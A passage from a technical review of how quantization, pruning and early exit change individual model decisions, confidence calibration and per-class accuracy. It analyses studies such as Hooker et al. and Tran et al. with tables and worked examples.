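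A method can therefore do well on average while protecting close decisions poorly. Yang, Hou and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding questions with small margins to the calibration data (*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, 2026). They quantized eight models to 4 bits with GPTQ and compared different mixtures of these questions and ordinary text. A mixture of three-quarters small-margin questions and one-quarter ordinary text best preserved the original models' decisions about whether a passage answers a question. Mixtures with a smaller share of small-margin questions worked better for multiple-choice tests.

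Preserving the original's decisions did not necessarily preserve its accuracy. Accuracy fell below the original's in 80.6% of the combinations of model and test with the three-quarters mixture, and in 76.4% when the calibration data came only from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Whether the choice of calibration data matters

Williams and Aletras tested how the choice of calibration text affects compressed models. They compressed nine language models with two quantization methods and two pruning methods, using ten samples of text from each of five sources. They tested the resulting 1,800 models on 11 tasks and found "substantial variations" in performance, mostly in the pruned models. When they pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, its accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%, depending only on which sample of web text they used. When they quantized the same model with GPTQ,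 its average accuracy across tasks was between 63.1% and 63.3% for all five sources, compared with 64.3% before compression.

Paglieri and colleagues used stranger calibration data, including random punctuation and text in many languages. OPT 6.7B got much worse when calibrated on random punctuation or on most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, did about as well with punctuation as with ordinary text. Calibrating on a test's own questions and answers didn't significantly raise the score on that test.

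Other results suggest that the effect depends on the method and the model. *LLMC* (2024) reports that GPTQ gave slightly better perplexity on WikiText when the calibration text had a similar mix of tokens. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that GPTQ needed examples of reasoning to compress reasoning models well, while several other methods were much less sensitive to the choice of calibration data. Paglieri and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity, which can both stay the same while answers change, so the newer models may still have given different answers with different calibration data.

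Singh tested whether a different random sample from the same source can change which of two compression methods looks better. He compressed four models to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of web text. For each sample, the two methods received the same passages in the same order. He then tested the models on MMLU and on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, which gave eight comparisons.

| Model | Test | Average gap between methods (points) | GPTQ range across samples (points) | AWQ range across samples (points) | Did the better method change? |
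| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | Yes |

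The ranking of the methods reversed in five of the eight comparisons, above the threshold of three Singh had set in advance. In seven of the eight, changing the sample moved at least one method's accuracy by as much as the average gap between the methods. On GSM8K, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on average, but 17.7% of answers were right in one version and wrong in the other.

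A reversal only requires that different methods win on any two of the five calibration samples. If two methods were equally good and a coin toss decided the winner on each sample, this would happen 94% of the time. The reversals therefore show that the gaps between the methods are small compared with the effect of the sample. Averages over all five samples were more stable. When Singh repeatedly resampled the questions and calibration samples, the ranking of the averages changed in fewer than 5% of trials in six of the eight comparisons.

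The MMLU results are stronger evidence than the GSM8K results. MMLU has enough questions to measure the effect of the sample clearly, and the ranking reversed for two of the four models. On GSM8K, the ranking reversed for three of the four, but the average gap for those three was too small to measure reliably with 1,000 questions.

Singh argues that his results are compatible with those of Paglieri and colleagues, because a method's accuracy can be fairly stable and still vary by more than the small gap between two methods. He is right that this variation can change which method ranks higher, but some of his ranges are hard to call stable. Under GPTQ, changing the sample of ordinary web text used for calibration moved Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score by up to 6.4 points. GPTQ's MMLU scores also varied more than AWQ's for all four models, which fits GPTQ's heavier use of the calibration data. An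 engineer who compares the two methods on one calibration sample each could easily choose the wrong one.

### What happens to the model's confidence

Quantization can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to two options before quantization and 0.95 and 0.05 afterwards. A company that has a person review every answer with a confidence below 0.9 would catch the original model's answer but not the compressed model's.

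Confidence calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and is unrelated to calibration data. To measure it, researchers usually group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) compressed models from four families to 4 bits with GPTQ. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been least confident, as the margin argument predicts. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-7B's average probability for the true answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%, and Mistral-7B's from 61.1% to 59.7%. Calibration error usually rose, though it fell for some small models on BoolQ.

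Confidence in the true answer probably fell mostly because the models got fewer answers right, not because they became less sure of their answers. They gave about 96% of the probability to their chosen answer both before and after quantization. When a model is that confident, the average probability it gives to the true answer is almost the same as its accuracy. In the original models, the two figures were within 0.3 points. If a model switches from a confident right answer to an equally confident wrong one, the probability it gives to the true answer falls, even though it is just as confident in its choice.

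Later work found the same pattern in small models. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), the calibration error of a 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits, because its accuracy fell while its confidence in its chosen answers stayed about the same. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.240 to 0.284. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that average confidence was only slightly lower at 4 bits in most cases, but dropped more for some combinations of model and dataset.

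Quantization can also improve confidence calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) studied models that match images with text. Those trained on carefully selected data tended to be underconfident, and quantization could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Models trained on noisier web data tended to be overconfident, and quantization increased their calibration error. The improvements depended on further training with quantization in place, since rounding a finished model generally made its confidence less reliable.

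Engineers can correct some of this damage after compression. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier successful recalibration of quantized models as a sign that the distortion is systematic. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same number. This changes the model's confidence but keeps the options in the same order, so it can't restore an answer that quantization has changed.

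If quantization mostly changes uncertain answers, a changed answer might be a useful warning that the original was wrong. Khan and T tested this by giving each question to an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B and to a copy with fewer bits. They scored each warning signal by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. The best measure of disagreement between the two copies scored 0.684, but the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty scored 0.682 without a second copy. Running the 8-bit copy again with the answer options in a different order scored 0.732.

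## Why pruning harms some classes and rare examples more than others

Pruning removes selected weights, whereas quantization changes almost all of them. A weight that makes no difference to most photographs can still matter for a rare class or an unusual picture, and removing it may lower accuracy on those inputs while barely changing overall accuracy. Researchers have found these uneven losses in many heavily pruned models, but the evidence is weaker at moderate sparsity. Some of the damage comes from how engineers spread the pruning across layers.

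### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Activation-aware methods also consider the activation each weight multiplies, because a small weight matters more when its activation is large. Wanda, for example, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its activation on the calibration data, then removes the weights with the smallest products in each row. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its activation is usually about 10, while another is 0.5 and its activation is usually about 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the first because it is the smaller weight, but Wanda would remove the second because its product is about 0.25, compared with about 1.0 for the first.

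Magnitude pruning and Wanda can both remove weights that matter only for rare inputs. Magnitude pruning ignores inputs, and Wanda combines each feature's values across all inputs into one number. That number is small for a feature that is strong in one image in 10,000 and absent from the rest. Good average results can therefore hide damage to specific behaviors. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that Wanda raised one language model's perplexity by only 3.5% but its bias score by 83.7%.

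Structured pruning, which removes whole blocks of weights, can cause the same kind of hidden damage. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), removing layers from a speech recognizer lowered its average error but raised the error for the ethnic group it already served worst.

Engineers also decide how to spread the removals across layers. Per-layer pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer, while global pruning ranks all the network's weights together, so a layer with many large weights keeps a larger share of its weights.

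Pruned models usually need further training, called finetuning, to recover accuracy. Engineers either prune in one step and then finetune, or remove weights gradually during training. Both approaches change the remaining weights, so some decision changes come from the extra training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) separated the effects of pruning and finetuning by finetuning one copy of an image classifier without pruning it. The original classifier sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 83.7% accuracy. The finetuned copy scored 81.6% and chose a different class from the original on 10.0% of images. Another copy, pruned to 70% sparsity with Wanda and then finetuned, scored 80.4% and differed from the original on 12.2% of images. Finetuning alone could account for most of the decision changes.

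### Why some classes depend more on the removed weights

Zhang also tested whether different classes depend on different weights. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched the original network for a small set of units that could reproduce its decisions about that class when every other unit was fixed at its average value. These sets contained about 15% of the units. Zhang then removed 70% of the network's weights without finetuning, which reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Putting back removed weights inside the alligator set restored accuracy to 92%. Across all 100 classes, doing this reversed 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the right class, while putting back the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

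A method that ranks weights without regard to class can therefore damage one class more than another. In finetuned models with 90% sparsity, classes with larger sets tended to lose more accuracy, although the rank correlation was only moderate (about 0.4).

Rare classes and atypical examples are also at a disadvantage because training, including finetuning after pruning, reduces the average error over all examples. If the remaining weights can't fit every example, fitting the common ones lowers that average most. Hooker and colleagues suggest that large networks use much of their capacity on uncommon examples. Accuracy on those examples would then fall first when pruning reduces that capacity.

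### A bound on a group's extra loss

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace uneven damage to two properties of the original model. They measure error by the loss, which for a classifier is the negative log-probability of the right class. The loss is 0.01 if the model gives the right class a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. A group's excess loss, *R*(*a*), is its average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. They prove that

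*R*(*a*) ≤ ‖*g*ₐ‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ × λₐ × ‖Δ‖² + terms of order ‖Δ‖³

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Δ is the list of changes to the weights, and ‖Δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pruning a weight of 0.1 changes it by −0.1.
- *g*ₐ is the group's gradient. It has one entry per weight, giving how fast the group's average loss rises as that weight increases. ‖*g*ₐ‖ is the length of this list, called the gradient norm.
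- λₐ is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, a table of how each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction where it curves most.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian gives how quickly that slope changes. Suppose pruning changes the weights by ‖Δ‖ = 0.5. For a group with a gradient norm of 0.1 and a Hessian eigenvalue of 2, the first two terms add up to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. For a group with a gradient norm of 0.4 and an eigenvalue of 6, they add up to 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95. The second group's loss could rise about three times as much, although pruning removed the same weights for both.

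Tran and colleagues then explain why a small group might have a large gradient. Training ideally ends where the average gradient over all examples is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce the loss further. With two groups of sizes *n*ₐ and *n*_b, this means that

*n*ₐ*g*ₐ + *n*_b*g*_b = 0, so ‖*g*_b‖ = (*n*ₐ/*n*_b) × ‖*g*ₐ‖

If group *a* has 900 examples and group *b* has 100, group *b*'s average gradient must be nine times as long as group *a*'s for the two groups' total gradients to balance.

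The same equation means that the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. To a first approximation, any change to the weights that raises one group's loss lowers the other's, so pruning could help the smaller group. The derivation shows that the smaller group is more sensitive per example, but not that pruning will harm it. It also covers only two groups. With three or more, a small group can have a small gradient while the gradients of two larger groups balance each other. The gradients also don't balance exactly if training stops before the optimum or penalizes large weights, as it did in the paper's experiments.

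The Hessian connects the bound to the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class model gives an example a probability *p* of belonging to the first class. One part of the limit on λₐ is proportional to the group's average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 on the boundary, where *p* is 0.5, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The other part grows with the model's errors. A group with many uncertain or wrong answers can therefore have a more sharply curved loss. Quantization also changes uncertain and wrong answers most often.

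### What happened to the face classifiers

Tran and colleagues tested their account on UTKFace, more than 20,000 photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained networks to predict ethnicity, removed the smallest weights and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy for the largest group, labelled White and making up 42% of the images, hardly changed as sparsity increased, and rose at high sparsity. The smallest group, labelled Others, made up 7% of the images. It started with lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm, and its accuracy fell sharply. In a separate test, repeating one group's training images up to 20 times reduced that group's gradient norm, as the derivation predicts.

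In the ethnicity experiments, the groups were also the classes the model predicted. A pruned model that guesses the most common class when unsure will get more White faces right and more of the others wrong, even if all the faces are equally hard to classify. The results can't separate this explanation from the one based on gradients.

Heavier pruning sometimes narrowed the gaps. In one test, Tran and colleagues pruned a small network that predicted ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity, 18.6 at 50%, 15.2 at 70% and 13.4 at 90%. Training the pruned network to have similar losses for every group reduced the gap at 90% sparsity to 5.0 points, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%.

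An upper bound can't show which group pruning will harm more, because it only limits how much each group's loss can rise. In the numerical example, loss might not rise at all for the group with the limit of 0.95, while it rises by 0.30 for the other group. A group reaches its limit only if the weight changes point in the worst possible direction, which is unlikely in a network with millions of weights. The bound is also most informative for small changes, and removing 90% of the weights is a large change. Loss can also rise without changing any answers, since a model may become less confident while still choosing the right class.

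### Thirty trainings per setting

Hooker and colleagues measured the damage class by class and image by image. For every setting, they trained 30 networks from random starting points so that random differences between training runs would largely average out. The images came from ImageNet, the ten-class CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the networks sorted by hair color. Magnitude pruning removed weights gradually during training, while quantization rounded the weights of trained networks.

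To test a class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then compared the 30 results from the compressed networks with the 30 from the originals using Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two samples. They counted a class as affected if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5% of the time.

An image's modal label is the label that a set of networks chooses most often for it. If the original and compressed networks have different modal labels for an image, the image is considered affected and is called a "pruning identified exemplar". Neither label has to be correct, so an exemplar is closer to a decision change than to a flip, but it is based on comparing two sets of networks instead of two individual models.

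The ImageNet test has 1,000 classes and 50,000 images:

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights (float16) | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (dynamic range) | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
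| 8-bit weights (fixed point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about 4 points, but the modal label changed for 10.3% of the images. The original networks classified only 39.8% of those images correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Some affected classes did better relative to the average and others worse, and the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Heavily pruned networks also lost more accuracy on blurred and noisy images.

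The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where pruning significantly affected at most two of the ten classes. The paper also describes 16.2% of the CelebA test images as exemplars at 90% sparsity, but this conflicts with its other figures. It reports about 50% accuracy on those images, so they alone would produce an overall error rate of about 8%, yet the original and pruned networks both had error rates below 6%.

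Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which were exemplars. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of exemplars and 8.9% of other images. They found several objects, such as a canoe with a paddle, in 59.2% of exemplars and 39.5% of the others. They thought 43.6% of exemplars required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Visual corruption such as blur was about equally common in both groups (13.7% and 14.4%).

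Pruning therefore mostly affected images that are hard to label, and some of them have no single right answer. For example, a changed label may do no harm if the picture shows both a canoe and a paddle. Evaluators should check such images by hand before counting every exemplar as an error.

### How many of these changes come from compression

The float16 row lists 58 affected classes and 2,019 exemplars, even though storing a trained network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 changes its scores very little. Chance can explain most of the affected classes. Hooker and colleagues tested 1,000 classes at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so they would expect about 50 significant results even if compression did nothing.

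The exemplars depend on which networks were compared. The paper's main text says that a separate set of networks was trained for each compression method. The appendix adds that the networks were quantized after training, but it doesn't match each quantized network to an original in the baseline. The float16 counts also suggest separate training, because almost every modal label would have stayed the same if the 16-bit networks had been copies of the 30 originals.

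Two separately trained sets of networks can disagree about an ambiguous picture even without compression. Suppose each network has an even chance of answering "canoe" or "paddle". The most common answer among 30 networks is then about equally likely to be either one, so two sets of 30 will disagree about half the time. The 2,019 exemplars in the float16 row therefore mostly come from retraining churn.

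The 8-bit rows have only 74 and 174 more exemplars than the float16 row, which gives little reason to think that 8-bit quantization changed which images were difficult for the networks. Their class counts, 119 and 144, are well above 58, so it probably did affect some classes. However, chance could account for a third or more of those in each row.

The same comparison weakens the results for light pruning. At 30% sparsity, there were fewer exemplars than with float16 and only ten more affected classes. At 50%, the number of affected classes was clearly higher, but the number of exemplars was not. The evidence is strong at 70% and 90%. At 70%, 372 classes were affected and there were 1.5 times as many exemplars as with float16. At 90%, 637 classes were affected and there were 2.5 times as many exemplars. Chance would explain only about 50 of the affected classes at each level.

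Hooker and colleagues also conclude that quantization causes less uneven harm than pruning, citing 119 affected classes after fixed-point 8-bit quantization and 637 after 90% pruning. But the pruned networks had lost 4.1 points of accuracy and the quantized ones only 0.2. Networks pruned to 30% sparsity had the same accuracy as the quantized ones, 76.46%, and fewer affected classes (68 compared with 119). The table therefore shows that heavy pruning does more uneven damage than 8-bit quantization, but not that pruning does more at the same accuracy.

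The class test can also count classes as affected when pruning has an even effect. Hooker and colleagues define an even effect as every class losing the same proportion of its accuracy, but their test compares differences in percentage points. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by 5.3% of its original value. If every class lost that proportion, a class with 95% accuracy would lose 5.1 points and one with 40% would lose 2.1, and the test could count both as affected.

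### Pruning with little added bias

Pruning can harm some classes more than others even when all classes are the same size, so class size can't be the whole explanation. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) used image sets with balanced classes and compared each class's recall, the share of its examples that the model gets right, with overall accuracy. Heavy pruning made weak classes relatively weaker and strong classes relatively stronger, especially on harder tasks, while moderate pruning brought the classes closer together.

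Good and colleagues measure disparity relative to the model's average accuracy. In their example, a model has 80% accuracy, and its two classes have recalls of 90% and 70%. After pruning, accuracy falls to 60% and the recalls fall to 70% and 50%. Both classes lose 20 points, so the gap between them is unchanged. But each class now differs from the average by a sixth of the average instead of an eighth, so the disparity has widened by their measure. The weaker class's recall is also now at the level of guessing.

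In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) pruned networks much further than Hooker and colleagues did, and at first this did little harm. Their networks predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of the faces in CelebA, such as whether a person was smiling. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% in the original networks to 91.5% with 98% of the weights removed.

The main measure was bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. If women are 60% of the people with wavy hair but 65% of those the model labels as having it, the amplification is 0.05. Amplification increased only slightly up to about 95% sparsity and more clearly beyond that. Adjusting the score each attribute needed for a "yes" almost eliminated the bias at up to 90% sparsity.

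The original network predicted the rarer value of an attribute about 90% as often as it occurred. At the highest sparsity, with 99.5% of the weights removed, this fell to 81%, although average accuracy was still 0.7 points above the original's. A model can get more answers right overall while recognizing uncommon attributes less often, because the common value is usually correct.

Iofinova and colleagues believe they got better results than Hooker and colleagues because they pruned globally instead of layer by layer and trained for longer. The number of attributes a network learned also mattered. Pruning hardly changed bias amplification in networks that learned only one attribute, but even before pruning, these networks were about as biased as the 99.5% sparse network that learned all 40. Bias amplification is different from a loss of recall, so these results don't rule out the class-level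 damage that Hooker and colleagues found on ImageNet.

The images whose modal labels changed were mostly those the original networks had been unsure of, so an engineer can find many of the vulnerable images before pruning. Replacing the sparsest network's answers with the correct ones for the 5% of images with the most uncertain predictions reduced its average bias amplification by 23%, and doing so for 10% reduced it by 35%. Using the original network's answers instead of the correct ones also reduced it substantially.

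### Damage from a single small layer

In some networks, most of the harm to particular classes comes from pruning one layer too heavily. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studied small networks that sort internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. The main network's first layer had 64 filters (small sets of weights that each detect one pattern), with three weights each, or 192 in total. Pruning 80% of the weights in each layer left this layer with 38. Almost half its filters lost all three weights, so they no longer received any information about the traffic.

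Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each type and averages the results over all types, halved from 0.542 to 0.271. Performance fell substantially on 17 of the 34 types. For one attack by the Mirai malware, recall fell by 81.5 percentage points.

Biswas then left the first layer unpruned and pruned the rest as before. This kept only 154 more weights, but macro-F1 recovered to 0.529 and only two types were still damaged. Recall for the Mirai attack now fell by only 1.5 points. Global pruning also worked, with a macro-F1 of 0.527 and no damaged types, because it kept 71% of the first layer while removing the same number of weights overall. Quantizing part of the network to 8 bits, or storing all of it in 16 bits, did no harm.

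Further experiments support this explanation. Damage increased as Biswas pruned more of the first layer while keeping the pruning of the other layers fixed. A different kind of network that had tolerated heavy pruning elsewhere also failed once its first layer had only 38 weights left.

The weights left after pruning were still largely usable. The network rescales each filter's output using a stored average, and some of these averages were wrong after finetuning. Recomputing them from unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, raised macro-F1 to 0.502 and reduced the number of damaged types from 17 to one.

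Biswas estimates that pruning the first layer caused about 95% of the loss in macro-F1 on this dataset and 75% on a second one. The two types that remained damaged were floods of traffic that closely resemble other attacks in the dataset, which fits the idea that classes near a decision boundary are vulnerable. As Biswas points out, the finding doesn't explain the results for large image networks, whose first layers have thousands of weights and are usually left unpruned. A 16-point fall would also worry any evaluator, so this is not a case of stable accuracy hiding the damage. But the finding does show that engineers shouldn't assume that using fewer weights makes uneven damage unavoidable.

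### Checking a pruned model class by class

An evaluator can start by making a separate two-by-two table for each class, as in the earlier example of rare diseases, and calculating the change in each class's recall, but the results are noisy for small classes. ImageNet has 50 test images per class. If six answers in a class flip and each is equally likely to go either way, recall will typically change by about 5 points by chance. Zhang found similar variation. Finetuning without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes by a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning to 70% sparsity before finetuning added changes with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. When Zhang split each class's images into halves, the accuracy losses at 70% sparsity agreed only moderately between the halves (a correlation of 0.49). At 90% sparsity they agreed better (0.70), so more of the differences between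 classes were real.

Testing many classes creates false alarms, as the float16 row shows. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a class would need at least 16 flips, all from right to wrong, to be flagged. In a class of 50 images, that is a 32-point fall in accuracy, so the correction would miss most real damage. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged classes. Either method would work better with more test examples for the classes that matter most.

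A good average doesn't help a user who depends on the worst class, so that class's accuracy should be measured separately. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) tracks the accuracy of the least accurate class at each level of pruning, which can reveal a collapse before the average falls. However, a search through 1,000 classes for the largest fall in accuracy will always find a big one. With an average of six random flips per class of 50 images, the largest fall would be around 16 points even if pruning harmed no class in particular. Evaluators can get a fairer estimate by using half the images to find the class with the largest fall and the other half to measure that fall.

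Biswas counts a class as damaged if its recall falls by at least 10 points and by more than twice its normal variation between separately trained unpruned networks, in at least three of five pairs of unpruned and pruned networks. The 10-point minimum excludes trivial changes, and the repeated pairs exclude most accidents of a single training run. If the pruned model was finetuned, the comparison should also include an unpruned copy with the same finetuning, as in Zhang's study.

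An evaluator who checks only recall can miss false alarms. Biswas's badly pruned network labelled 56.3% of harmless traffic as an attack, up from 28.6% before pruning. Its F1 score for distinguishing attacks from harmless traffic still rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972, because it missed fewer attacks. The evaluator should therefore also record how often the model wrongly assigns each class.

If some classes are damaged, the next step is to count the remaining weights in each layer. A small layer that has lost most of its weights is a likely cause. The engineer can test this by leaving that layer unpruned or pruning globally to the same overall sparsity.

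## How early exit changes the answer as well as the cost

Early exit can change a model's answers even though it removes no weights, because some inputs skip the last layers. If an early layer produces a confident but wrong prediction, the later layers that might have corrected it never run. Accuracy can stay the same because other inputs exit with right answers that the later layers would have made wrong.

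### The exit rule and its boundaries

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers attached to some of its intermediate layers, and it stops at the first one whose confidence reaches a threshold. If none does, the network uses the last layer's prediction. Lowering the threshold saves more computation but generally reduces accuracy, as Jazbec, Timans and colleagues explain in *Fast yet Safe* (2024).

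Engineers can freeze a trained network and train only the added classifiers, which leaves the last layer's answers unchanged. They can also train the whole network together with the classifiers, which makes the early classifiers more accurate but changes the network's weights and, with them, the last layer's answers. An evaluator then has two baselines, the original network and the retrained one with all its layers running. Below, "full network" means the early-exit network with all its layers running.

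If photographs are again dots on a sheet of paper, each classifier labels the dots in its own region, where it is the first to reach the threshold. On an early classifier's decision boundary, the top two classes tie, so neither has a probability above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, an input on the boundary always moves on to the next layers. The early classifier labels dots far to one side of its boundary "cat" and dots far to the other side "dog". Dots in the band between go to a later classifier, whose boundary may be in a different place.

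With early exit, the answer can also change at the edges of this band. Suppose the early classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.901 for "cat", so the photograph exits with that label. A nearly identical photograph scores 0.899 and continues to the last layer, which labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.99. Neither answer came from a near-tie, so the full network's margins, which help predict the answers that quantization changes, can fail to predict some of the answers that early exit changes.

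Now suppose a network with one early classifier labels 1,000 photographs, and 600 of them leave early:

| | Left early | Ran all layers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 540 | 248 | 788 |
| Only the full network right | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Only the early exit right | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 36 | 152 | 188 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80% with or without early exit, but 24 answers flip between right and wrong. That is 2.4% of all the photographs and 4% of those that left early. The other 400 can't flip, because they get the full network's answer. Suppose also that the early and full answers differ on 9 of the 36 early-leaving photographs where both are wrong. Early exit then changes 33 answers in all.

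### Overthinking

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, gave an early account of where the gains come from. They attached six classifiers to VGG-16, an image network, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through its computation. The network's last layer sorted small photographs into 200 classes with 59% accuracy, but at least one of the seven classifiers, counting the last layer, was right on 75% of the photographs. On 16% of the photographs, therefore, an intermediate classifier was right and the last layer was wrong.

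Kaya and colleagues call overthinking "destructive" when later layers change a right answer to a wrong one, and "wasteful" when the answer is already right and the remaining layers only add computation. They suggest that the first classifier responds to the general shape of an object, while later layers pick up details that can mislead. The last layer labeled one photograph of a banana "ice cream" because of the exposed top. More often, the last layer was right and the first classifier was wrong. The first classifier recognized typical cats and dogs but failed when the animal was partly hidden or the picture was zoomed out.

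The 16% is also an upper limit on corrections, since early exit can correct an answer only if an earlier classifier had it right. When Kaya and colleagues limited average computation to 75% of the original, accuracy was 58.5%, against 58.6% for the full network. Because accuracy barely changed, about as many answers became wrong as became right. Up to 16% could have changed in each direction, for a flip rate of up to 32%. The real rate was probably much lower. Right answers that the last layer would have overturned had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so most of those photographs didn't exit early.

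### Overconfident classifiers

Suppose an early classifier is right on only 70% of the inputs for which its confidence is 0.9 or more. With a threshold of 0.9, all those inputs exit there, and 30% of them get a wrong answer. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, show this with a simple photograph of a snake and an image network that has a classifier after every layer. The early classifiers gave wrong answers with increasing confidence, and with a threshold of 0.75 the photograph would exit at the fifth layer with the wrong label.

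Their remedy replaces confidence with measured accuracy. An engineer runs labelled held-out images through the network, groups each layer's answers into 50 bands by confidence and records the share of correct answers in each. In use, an image exits the network at a layer when the recorded accuracy for its band reaches a chosen target. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a large network with this rule scored 73.1%, while a smaller network that needed at least as much computation scored 71.2%.

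The recorded accuracy may still be too high at later layers. If the bands include all the held-out images, they include easy ones that would have exited earlier in actual use. The images that reach the sixth layer in use are those that did not exit at the first five, so they are probably harder. The rule also targets accuracy rather than agreement with the full network, so an image can exit with a wrong answer that the full network would have got right, as long as enough others in its band are right.

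*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that better confidence calibration is the wrong goal. Calibration concerns only whether the current classifier is right, but the value of continuing also depends on whether a later one would do better. Under the paper's ideal rule, an input exits if the current answer is right or if no later classifier will be right. A photograph that every classifier gets wrong should therefore exit at the first one. Well-calibrated classifiers give it low confidence, so it runs through every layer and still gets a wrong answer.

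The ideal rule requires the correct label, so Kubaty and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict its decision from the highest class probabilities at the current and earlier exits. On CIFAR-100, with a quarter of the full computation, accuracy was 71.4% with ordinary confidence, 71.9% after temperature scaling and 73.3% with the add-ons. But the add-ons had a higher average calibration error, 0.15 compared with 0.02 after temperature scaling. On ImageNet, with the same share of computation, the add-ons beat temperature scaling by only about 0.8 percentage points in accuracy.

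Kubaty and colleagues also made a network deliberately overconfident, and it outperformed the calibrated version when both used the same amount of computation. This is compatible with the snake example because each network could have its own threshold, and a stricter threshold can offset general overconfidence. Overconfidence does harm when the threshold is fixed in advance, or when some classifiers are more overconfident than others.

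Even the ideal exit rule would change some answers. If every classifier mislabels a photograph, the rule would return the first classifier's wrong label, which may differ from the full network's wrong label. Neither accuracy nor the flip rate would detect that change.

### Corrupted images

Blur or noise can lower any compressed model's accuracy, but in an early-exit network it also affects how many layers run. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) tested networks like those of Kaya and colleagues on small photographs corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression.

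They define two kinds of mistake, counting only images that at least one classifier gets right. Underthinking means that an image leaves before the first classifier that is right. Overthinking means that it leaves after that classifier, with a wrong answer. Both definitions compare the exit with the best possible one, whereas a flip compares it with the full network. The following cases, for a network with three early exits, show the difference:

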